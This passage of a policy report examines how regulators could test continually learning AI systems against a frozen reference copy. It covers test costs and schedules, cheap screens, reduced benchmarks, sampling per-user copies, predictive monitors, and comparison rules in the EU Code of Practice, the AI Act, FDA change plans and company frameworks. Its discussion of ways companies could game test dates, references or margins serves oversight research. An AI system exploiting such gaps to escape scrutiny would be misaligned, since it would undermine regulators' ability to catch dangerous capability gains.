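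Expert grading is harder to scale. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes First Proof, a project in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems and produced 39 answers in ordinary mathematical prose. Thirty expert referees graded them, with two or three grading each answer, and the organisers would need the same effort again for every new system. A crossed test with ten tasks and one attempt at each would produce about as many answers, but one with 300 tasks and five attempts at each would produce 6,000.

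FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched in September 2026, needs no graders because a program checks the proofs, but eliciting a model's capabilities on it is still expensive. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a run of all 68 problems costs roughly $20,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the standard run, and three more when Epoch gave it extra attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. In a reference test, the tester would have to put the same effort into eliciting the frozen copy's capabilities.

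The same benchmark shows that a dollar limit is a poor test condition. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. Epoch corrected the scores afterwards, but the agent had planned its work around a wrong figure for its remaining budget. If a company halved the price of its adapted system between two rounds, a dollar limit would also give that system twice as many tokens, whereas a token limit would keep the conditions fixed.

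Tasks also become less useful once their solutions are published. The web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the set in about two months. Epoch can still compare frozen models by dropping any problem solved before a model's training data ends. A system that learns every day has no training cutoff, so the tester would have to drop each problem as soon as someone published a solution. Vanschoren suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months, which would have been too slow here.

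### The price of an old model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding from April 2024 to November 2025. Running the top-scoring model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Reaching any fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year.

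A reference copy doesn't grow, so the rise doesn't affect it. But much of the fall came from newer, more efficient models that matched the old scores, and the tester can't substitute one of those for the copy. Companies almost never changed the price of an existing proprietary model, and some old models became more expensive when the cheapest hosts dropped them. A tester who runs the copy independently can save around 30% a year as hardware gets cheaper, by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, but different hardware can change a model's answers.

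### A budget for one round

The cost of the model runs is

cost of a round = configurations × tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

A plain delta test has two configurations, and the crossed design, which mixes old and new parts, has four. With 300 tasks, five attempts and an assumed $4 per attempt, as arithmetic, a crossed round costs

4 × 300 × 5 × $4 = $24,000

The assumed $4 per attempt is slightly above the highest median on the leaderboard. The round would cost about $1,100 at $0.18 per attempt, $192,000 at $32, and $1.8 million at $300, the limit of FrontierMath Erdős. If the company replaced its certified model with next year's record-holder, and costs rose as Gundlach and colleagues found, the round would cost $72,000 to $432,000 instead of $24,000.

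The two mixed configurations only help find the cause of a gain, so the tester can store the frozen version and run those configurations later if the delta is large enough to matter. A routine round then costs $12,000, with no loss of accuracy.

| Schedule | Two configurations, per year | Four configurations, per year | Average wait after a sudden gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $624,000 | $1,248,000 | 3.5 days |
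| Monthly | $144,000 | $288,000 | 15 days |
| Quarterly | $48,000 | $96,000 | 46 days |

A gain can arrive at any point between two tests, so the average wait for a result is half the interval plus the length of the test. At Composer's fastest pace, 14 newer versions would appear during a 72-hour test.

Frequent testing helps much less against slow growth. A tester who divides a 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the year's tests has to make each test stricter as the number of tests rises. In the earlier case of 500 paired tasks, the smallest gain that a test usually detects is 6.7 points with four tests a year, 7.4 with twelve and 8.3 with 52. If a system gains 1 point a month, quarterly testing would usually detect the growth at the nine-month test, and weekly testing after a little over eight months. Weekly testing therefore costs thirteen times as much and detects the growth about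 three weeks sooner. For detecting slow growth, it is better to spend money on larger tests than on more frequent ones.

### A cheap screen before the full test

Running a small test often, and a full test when the small one looks suspicious, can give both speed and precision. Suppose that each week both systems attempt 60 tasks once, at $4 per attempt, which costs 60 × 2 × $4 = $480, and that their results differ on 20% of tasks. The saving depends on what counts as suspicious. The figures below are calculated assuming that each full test costs $24,000.

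| The tester orders a full test if the adapted system solves | Chance in a week if nothing has changed | Chance in a week after a 10-point gain | Cost per year if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 more tasks than the copy | 33% | 91% | About $440,000 |
| At least 6 more tasks than the copy | 6% | 56% | About $95,000 |

The sensitive screen raises so many false alarms that it costs more than running a full test every month. The stricter screen is cheap but misses a 10-point gain almost half the time. With 60 new tasks each week, the chance of missing that gain three weeks in a row would be about 9%, but the tester would need 3,120 tasks a year. If the tester reused the same 60 tasks, a screen that missed the gain once would probably miss it again.

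The screen should test dangerous capabilities directly, because a test of general capability, like the one Vanschoren would use to save money, could miss a gain in them. Vanschoren also suggests shared benchmarking infrastructure, which would spread the cost of environments over many companies.

### Fewer tasks, better chosen

Item response theory can show which tasks a tester could leave out. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced MMLU from about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to 100. They applied the theory to earlier models' results to group questions that were similar in difficulty and in the abilities they require. They kept one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. They then estimated a new model's score on the whole set from its answers to the 100. The estimate was off by about 2 points on average, and by no more than 4 for almost every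 model.

That trade-off works well for a leaderboard, but a capability delta contains two such errors. If they are independent, the delta will be off by about 2.8 points on average, more than half of a 5-point margin. The real error may be smaller, because a system and its own earlier version tend to get the same questions right. The method also held up well on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, so it may also work for a system that has adapted to one kind of work. But Polo and colleagues expect larger errors when a model fails easy questions and solves hard ones, or after a rapid rise in capability, which is when a regulator most needs an accurate figure.

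Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to spare. Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks. The reduced sets still ranked at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but they were much worse at reproducing scores on the full benchmarks. The share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga advises against using the rule for claims about absolute capability.

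A breach rule needs the size of the gain as well as its direction. Suppose 120 of 300 tasks fall in the middle band, and the adapted system gains 10 points on those and 2 points on the rest. Its gain is 5.2 points on the full set but 10 on the reduced set. The tester can still use the reduced set, provided the regulator set the margin for that set. It is harder to make up for the loss of the tasks that almost every agent failed, which the middle-band rule discards because they add noise to a ranking. In the dangerous-capability group, a first success on one of these tasks may be the most important result of the round, so the tester should keep some.

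Adaptive tests choose each question based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that questions with higher discrimination give more information, especially when their difficulty is close to the model's ability. But if the adapted system has improved, it will get harder questions than the reference copy, so the tester can no longer compare the two task by task.

### Reusing the reference copy's scores

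Running the reference copy once and reusing its scores would nearly halve the cost of a plain delta test. The tester would then have to trust that nothing else has changed, which is hard with a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name.

Even in a perfectly stable environment, reusing a score repeats its random error. If chance made the reference copy score 3 points too low in January, every delta for the rest of the year will be 3 points too high. Fresh runs of the reference copy would let such errors average out. More attempts in January would reduce the error and cost less than a new run every month.

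As a compromise, the tester can rerun the copy on a fifth of the tasks each round and reuse its earlier results for the rest if the new results agree with the old ones. With the figures above, that costs $1,200 instead of $6,000. It would catch a broken tool or a swapped model, but 60 tasks are too few to reveal a drift of 3 points. It therefore suits routine rounds, and the tester should rerun the copy in full before declaring a breach.

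### What should set off a test

A fixed calendar is the simplest way to decide when to test, and it leaves little to argue about. But the company knows the dates, so it could hold back an update until the day after a test, or slow the system's learning in the weeks before. Choosing the dates at random makes this harder.

Another option is to test after a fixed amount of learning, measured in training examples, computing power or growth in stored memory. A system in heavy use then gets more tests than an idle one. But the amount of learning doesn't reliably predict the gain in capability. At the rates Singh and colleagues measured in chess, a 5-point gain would take GPT-5.6 Sol about $17 of experience and Claude Fable 5 about $88, so a test triggered at $50 would come too late for GPT-5.6 Sol and too early for Claude Fable 5. A system can also gain a lot from very little learning, for example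 by repairing one file.

The third kind of trigger is an event, such as a new tool, a changed training method, a higher token limit or a report that the system did something it had failed to do in testing. Ndzomga recommends a full benchmark run at the start, for checks on drift and after a major jump in capability, with reduced sets in between. An event trigger leads to a prompt test, but only if somebody notices the event.

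The delays differ enough that a tester should use all three triggers and test at whichever comes first. With a quarterly test as the backstop, the delay for a gain that set off no other trigger would be 46 days on average and about three months at most, plus the length of the test. The EU's Code of Practice also defines trigger points for evaluations.

### A separate copy for every user

These figures are for a company that deploys one adapted system. If each user's copy learns separately, testing every copy multiplies the cost by the number of users. For a million users, a crossed round at $24,000 per copy would cost $24 billion, and even the $480 screen would cost $480 million. General-purpose products already keep separate memories for each user, but separately trained weights for each user are still hypothetical.

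Every user's copy descends from the same certified model, so one set of reference runs serves all of them. Testing 100 copies therefore takes 101 sets of runs, which cost $606,000 at $6,000 a set. Giving each copy its own reference runs would take 200 sets and cost $1.2 million. But with shared runs, an unlucky reference run would distort all 100 deltas in the same direction.

Testing a random sample of copies works well for estimating the average gain but badly for finding a rare dangerous copy. If one copy in a thousand has become dangerous, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any. The tester would need about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the dangerous one. Choosing copies with the largest memories, the heaviest use or users in sensitive fields should work better, although an inspector who runs a copy could read its user's notes, which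 may be private. The company could also limit how much any copy may learn before it resets. Testers could then train a few copies up to that limit on the most worrying material they can find, and measure how much capability they gain.

### Forecasting instead of retesting

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that retesting after every step of learning is infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn individually for each user, because there are too many tasks and too many copies to test. Researchers in traditional online learning could run a comprehensive test after each step because their systems learned a sequence of well-defined tasks.

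Their alternative, forecasting from controlled experience, moves most of the work to before release. In what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox, evaluators may script the system's experience, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next. Each measurement gives a training example that links the result to the system's earlier state and the experience that followed. Evaluators use many such examples to train a predictive monitor, which forecasts how a deployed copy will change and estimates the forecast's uncertainty.

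The scheme is attractive because the company pays for the expensive sandbox only once per certified model, and a forecast for each additional user should then cost very little. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer it as an idea to develop and test, and they concede that two obstacles could defeat it.

The first obstacle is the sensitivity to small differences mentioned earlier. If the differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather, forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon even if the evaluators know exactly how the system learns. The second is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour it settles into depending on where it starts. An assistant might, for example, keep retrieving the same notes, reinforcing one way of working. If no sandbox run starts near a dangerous attractor, the evaluators won't see it, however many runs they do. A system may have either problem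 without the other, and an adversary who chooses the system's experiences makes both worse. Showing that an obstacle is absent is also much harder than showing that it exists, which takes only one example.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that only trying will show whether any general-purpose learning system can avoid these problems. They propose starting with today's systems, which learn in context and through memory. They also want developers to build systems that are easier to forecast. Developers could use update rules that shrink small differences instead of amplifying them, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses learning or rolls it back.

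Forecasts and delta tests could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A monitor whose forecasts can't be trusted to clear a copy may still be good enough to choose which few hundred of a million copies to test. The measured deltas would then show whether the forecasts were right. Some of the tested copies would need to be chosen at random, because if the monitor chose them all, the tests would never reveal the copies it wrongly skipped.

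## How existing rules compare a changed model with an approved one

Several rules already require companies to compare a changed product with a previously assessed one. They differ in which version serves as the reference, how much change they tolerate and what happens when a product fails. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the closest equivalent to a reference test, but that test is meant to save companies work rather than to catch breaches.

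### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the market. Those companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's.

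The comparison rule is in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter. There Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a "safe reference model":

1. The company put the model on the market before the chapter's publication. Alternatively, the model has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, has the report.
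2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions of its own:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
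2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, all the model's scores are lower than the reference's or equal to them "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the two models, in capabilities, tools or safeguards for example, could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

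A company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An assistant retrained on security work might therefore qualify as similarly safe for biological risk but not for cyberattacks.

If a model qualifies, the company is exempt from some of the Code's more burdensome duties. It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of that report. In either case, it still has to assess the model and justify its similarity claim to the AI Office.

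A model that fails the comparison loses these exemptions. The company then carries out the full set of duties, and may still release the model if the risks are acceptable. In a reference test, by contrast, a gain above the margin is itself a violation.

### What "negligible" could mean

The Code gives no number for a negligible margin of error, and the phrase has at least two plausible readings. It might let a company ignore any difference that chance could explain, or it might require the company to keep the error itself negligible, which would require a precise test.

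If the two models' results differ on 20% of tasks in a paired comparison, as in the earlier examples, the 95% interval extends about 3.9 points either side of the measured difference with 500 tasks and 10.8 points with 66. On the lenient reading, a company could therefore run the 66-task test, find that its new model scored 10 points higher, and still declare the two equal. On the strict reading, narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take about 7,700 tasks, which is too many for a light-weight benchmark.

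Other parts of the chapter favour the strict reading. Companies must run these benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to standards of scientific rigour in Appendix 3. The chapter's glossary gives examples of how to meet them, such as using large enough samples, measuring statistical power and keeping test data out of training. A 66-task comparison would be hard to defend under these standards, although they don't set a minimum sample size either.

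The Code also tells companies to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This makes the comparison stricter, unlike the tolerance for small differences. Suppose the reference scores 42%, the new model scores 43% and the standard error of the difference is 2 points. Chance could explain the difference, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.9, so the company hasn't ruled out a gain of nearly 5 points. For the safety margin to have any effect, the company has to decide how large a gain would matter and show that the top of the interval lies below it. Feng and colleagues' medical policies also place the burden of proof on the maker.

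Some tolerance is unavoidable because the condition covers all relevant scores. If a company compared an exact copy of the reference with the reference on ten independent benchmarks, the copy would score higher on at least one of them 99.9% of the time (ignoring ties). The company also judges which benchmarks are relevant, so it could make the condition easier to meet by choosing few of them, or by choosing saturated ones on which neither model can improve.

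### A reference chosen by the company

The reference can be any model that meets the conditions, not only the certified version from which the system was adapted. It can be another company's model if the signatory has all the information, including the weights, that it would need to assess that model itself. The following cyberattack benchmark scores are invented to show how the choice of reference can decide the result.

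| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Certified version of an assistant | 42% |
| The same assistant after a year of adaptation | 52% |
| The company's most capable assessed model | 60% |

The assistant scores 10 points higher than its own certified version, which exceeds a margin of 5. It scores 8 points lower than the company's strongest model and meets the benchmark condition.

Allowing this is reasonable because if the AI Office has accepted a report on a more capable model that is already on sale, a weaker one probably adds little danger. This reasoning fails if the stronger model has tight safeguards that the assistant lacks, but the third condition covers differences in safeguards and should then block the comparison. The rule is therefore a sensible test of added risk, but it doesn't test whether the assistant has become too capable for its approval to still apply.

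Older models can serve as references even if they haven't gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as they meet the other conditions. When the chapter came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Those models are well behind today's best, so this exception will matter less each year, and mainly to companies with smaller products.

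Small capability gains could also add up across releases. A similarly safe model still goes through the risk assessment, with some parts reduced, but Appendix 2 does not prohibit using it as the reference for the next model. If a company treated a 1-point gain as negligible and compared each of ten releases with the one before, the last could score 10 points above the original reference model even though every comparison passed.

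The Code's main protection against this is fixed thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, each company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A model's risks must be acceptable by these criteria however small its latest change was. The company must also leave a safety margin, which should cover, for example, capability improvements after the assessment and tests that miss some of what a model can do.

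For a system that learns in use, the margin could be large. As an invented example, suppose a company sets a tier at 60% on an exploit benchmark, expects a gain of up to 8 points before the next assessment, and thinks its tests may understate the model's score by 5 points. It should then treat 47% as the threshold. In practice, the company sets both the tier and the margin.

The Code doesn't require companies to keep a reference model that can be run again. They must retain documentation for at least ten years after release, but their duty to protect a model's weights ends once they publish the weights or securely delete them. A company can therefore compare a new model with old scores, even if the tools, graders or elicitation methods have since changed.

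A reference can also lose its status, for example when better elicitation shows that it was more dangerous than its report claimed. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete everything it had skipped for that model. During those six months, the models can stay on the market with their exemptions, and a company that updated one of them monthly could release about six more versions.

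### Updates between assessments

Two other measures in the chapter apply to models that change after release. Measure 1.2 requires companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. The triggers may depend on time, training compute, the number of users, the compute available for answering, or the tools the model can use. Each company picks its own triggers and must justify them in its safety framework. These evaluations needn't meet the standards for a full evaluation, so they work like the weekly screen described earlier, and a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

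Measure 7.6 says when a company has to revise its report on the model. The test is whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give several examples, including:

- a material change in capabilities through further training, new tools or more compute for answering;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
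- a material improvement in evaluation methods, which covers a skill that testers missed the first time.

If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment and revised report before putting the change on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds. Companies also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing about a model has changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe.

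The distinction between deliberate and other changes is hard to apply to continual learning. A company that retrains a model on user feedback and ships the result has clearly made a deliberate change. When an agent improves by writing itself better notes, there is no release, and its maker may not know that it has improved. A regulator could argue that switching on the agent's memory was the deliberate change, and that the company should have assessed then what the memory might add. The company could reply that it changed nothing afterwards.

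The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations of systemic risk. At Composer's fastest retraining pace, about 134 versions would appear in those four weeks, so nobody could fully assess each one before release. A developer working at that speed on a model covered by the Code would have to argue that almost none of its updates were material.

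A delta test could provide some evidence for that claim. The report on a model must already list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting its risks would no longer hold. A company could state there that the case fails if the system gains more than a set number of points over its reference copy. The Code allows such a condition but doesn't require one.

It also does not clearly cover memory. The glossary defines a "model" in these comparisons as a single version, and versions can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A store of notes that grows from day to day does not fit neatly into any of those examples. It would probably fall under the list of risk sources, which includes the ability to learn new tasks adaptively and to self-improve.

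### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August and reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and lists their subjects as safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

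The main duty that a similarly safe model is exempt from is independent evaluation, so a company that relied on the exemption might now have to defend its choice of reference. But a request for information is only a preliminary step. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation, which could include a comparison with the reference.

The text hasn't changed since the July 2025 edition. The Commission has promised to review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signatories would then be invited to sign the new version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets another part of the chapter, on who inside a company answers for risk, and does not address Appendix 2.

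The signatories discussed a different kind of comparison when they met the AI Office in July 2026. Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk if a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The company then compares its model with a rival's product, so the risk it may accept rises whenever a rival becomes less careful. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wants such clauses used only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

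Outside critics mostly object to how much the companies decide for themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies, so their evaluations are hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that companies don't have to disclose how they judge whether an evaluation is conclusive or when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The margin of error in Appendix 2 would fit naturally in that classification.

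### Planned changes to high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and data quality. Most of these duties have not begun. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amending law in force since July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

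Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

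A system that ranks job applicants might retrain every month on recruiters' decisions. The provider might document the retraining procedure, the range within which accuracy may move and the largest permitted gap in error rates between men and women. Monthly updates within those limits would need no new assessment. If retraining pushed the gap beyond the limit and the system no longer met the Act's requirements, the change would be substantial. Starting to market the system for choosing which employees to dismiss would also be a substantial change, even if the weights stayed the same.

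The reference here is a written plan rather than a stored copy. Its advantage over a delta test is that the plan can cover any property the provider thought to describe, including fairness and purpose. But a vague plan allows many changes. And a change that adds an unforeseen capability is substantial only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose, so the definition might not cover a hiring tool that had learned to write malware.

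### A third of the original compute

Article 43(4) has no equivalent for general-purpose models, but the Commission had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. It published its guidelines on 18 July 2025 (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a modifier may become a provider in its own right if it brings about a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

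The indicator of a significant change is training compute:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The main test is a comparison with the original model, but if the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. Freshfields gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For other models, its duties cover only the modification.

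Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of capability gain, because the enhancement techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improve capability a lot for very little compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute would use 3 × 10²³, about 3% of the threshold. Better notes, tools or prompts use no training compute.

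Whether repeated updates cross the threshold depends on whether their compute is added together. A firm that retrained a model every month, each time with 5% of the original compute, would cross it in the seventh month on a running total, but never if each update were counted separately. Counting updates separately is like comparing each new model's scores with a reference that moves with every update, instead of a fixed one.

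The test may still be reasonable for its purpose, which is to assure thousands of firms that ordinary customisation won't make them regulated model developers. But a regulator who used it to detect forbidden capability gains would miss most of the cases that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Which earlier device counts in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with the question of which reference to compare against for much longer. Most new medical devices that need its clearance get it through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If the maker later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the maker must apply again.

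Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker compares each changed version with the one in its most recently cleared application and considers the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Ten small updates therefore count together, even if none would have required an application alone. The reference changes only when the FDA clears a new version, which is close to the recertification described earlier.

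This worked well for software that changed occasionally but was slow for AI that its makers retrain often. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users;
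- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A maker that follows the plan can release the updates without a new application. For each planned modification, the maker's impact assessment compares the modified device to the unmodified one. It also covers the effects of the modifications on one another and their combined effect. This guards against changes that pass when tested separately but fail when combined, as in the crossed table.

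Congress lets a maker seeking clearance for a new device use as its predicate only the version of an earlier device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. If the FDA clears software with a sensitivity of 85%, and planned updates lower it to 83%, which the plan allows, a later product still has to match the version that scored 85%. Without this rule, permitted losses could add up from one product to the next, which is the bio-creep described earlier.

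The same two rules would suit a capability limit with the direction reversed. The tester would add up all the changes since the last approval, and the company could never use a gain made under an approved plan as the starting point for the next one. The plan itself would be harder to borrow, because the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't list everything the assistant might learn, whereas a maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans can list the changes it expects and the tests that matter.

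### Developers' own triggers

AI companies also set their own rules for when a changed model needs a new assessment. Several first used numerical thresholds based on "effective compute", which combines raw training compute with improvements in algorithms. If a better method makes training twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even though the number of operations stays the same.

| Company and date of policy | What leads to a new assessment | Compared with |
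|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Earlier training |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | The last evaluation |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times the effective compute, as judged by automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment |
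| OpenAI, April 2025 | Among other things, an incremental update with an unexpectedly significant capability gain | The existing version |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Earlier versions of the model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, with further analysis when a new model is significantly more capable | The models in the latest risk report |

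Anthropic's fourfold trigger was the closest of these rules to a delta test. Its reference was a particular model, replaced only after a new comprehensive assessment, so small increases added up. If each update raised effective compute by half, the total would be about 3.4 times the reference after three updates, below the trigger, and 5.1 times after four. The six-month limit caught improvements that were too gradual or too hard to express as compute. Crossing the trigger obliged Anthropic to look more closely but was not a violation.

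The later policies in the table use words like "material" and "significantly" instead of such a multiple. This wording lets a company respond to a dangerous gain that used little compute, which a multiple could miss, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company should have tested and didn't. The regular schedule in Anthropic's 2026 policy partly makes up for this, since anyone can check whether a report is late.

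All three companies use comparisons to decide when to assess a model and fixed thresholds to decide what follows. Whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't depend on its starting point. Anthropic has capability thresholds, Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", and OpenAI distinguishes between "High" and "Critical" capability in each field it tracks. In OpenAI's 2025 text, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

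A model far below a capability threshold can improve a great deal and face only another assessment, while a model just below it can cross with a small gain. OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates is also limited to unexpected gains. A company that had planned for its assistant to become much better at finding software flaws could argue that the improvement was expected and so did not meet the trigger.

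## How large a gain should count as a breach

Under the developers' own frameworks, a model that sets off a trigger usually gets another assessment. A breach rule instead attaches a penalty to a numerical threshold, so somebody has to justify the threshold. The 5-point margin in the examples so far is only an illustration. Statistics can show the smallest gain a test will detect, but regulators need other grounds for deciding how large a gain to accept.

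A regulator can set the threshold for a breach as a margin in benchmark points, a fixed level of capability, an amount of frontier progress measured in months or computing power, or a rise in expected harm.

### A margin in benchmark points

The examples so far use this kind of line. Anyone who has both sets of results can check the subtraction. The margin covers gains from notes and tools as well as from new weights, and it works even if nobody knows at what score a system becomes dangerous.

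A fixed margin in percentage points treats equal gains alike, even though they can matter very differently. Suppose an attacker can recognise a working exploit and keeps trying until one appears. If the success rate rises from 1% to 6%, the average number of attempts falls from 100 to about 17. If the rate rises from 47% to 52%, the average falls only from 2.1 to 1.9. Both gains are 5 points, but only the first makes much difference to the attacker. A regulator also has to set a new margin whenever the tester moves to a harder benchmark, because a point there represents a different change in capability.

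### A fixed level of capability

A fixed level describes an ability that no system may have without stronger safeguards, or at all. The tester checks whether the adapted system has the ability and doesn't need a reference copy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its levels by working backwards from "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the comparison stays at 2021, the level doesn't rise as AI tools improve.

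A tester who uses a fixed capability level catches a dangerous system whether it became dangerous in one jump or through a series of small gains. But the tester misses all growth below that level, and two competent testers may disagree about whether a system has reached it. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so testers have to decide how many systems count as "many".

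### Months of frontier progress

Benchmark points mean little to most people, so a regulator might prefer to say that a system may gain no more than the whole field gains in a certain time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives an exchange rate. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Then

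months of progress = 12 × gain ÷ points per year

A gain of 3 points is worth 2.6 months at 14 points a year and 2.4 months at 15.

Time horizons need a logarithm, because they grow by multiplication. Epoch AI likewise works with their logarithm, on which progress is close to a straight line. The conversion is

months of progress = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

If time horizons double every four months, a 1.5-fold rise equals 4 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.3 months of progress. At METR's faster estimate of a doubling every 89 days, it equals about 1.7 months.

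Companies sometimes release an updated model under its old name, and these updates show how a 3-point margin on Epoch's index would work in practice. The values in the last two columns are calculated.

| Model and versions | Gain in index points | Months of progress at 14 points a year | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Within |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Within |
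| DeepSeek-R1, January to May 2025 | 2.3 | 1.9 | Within |
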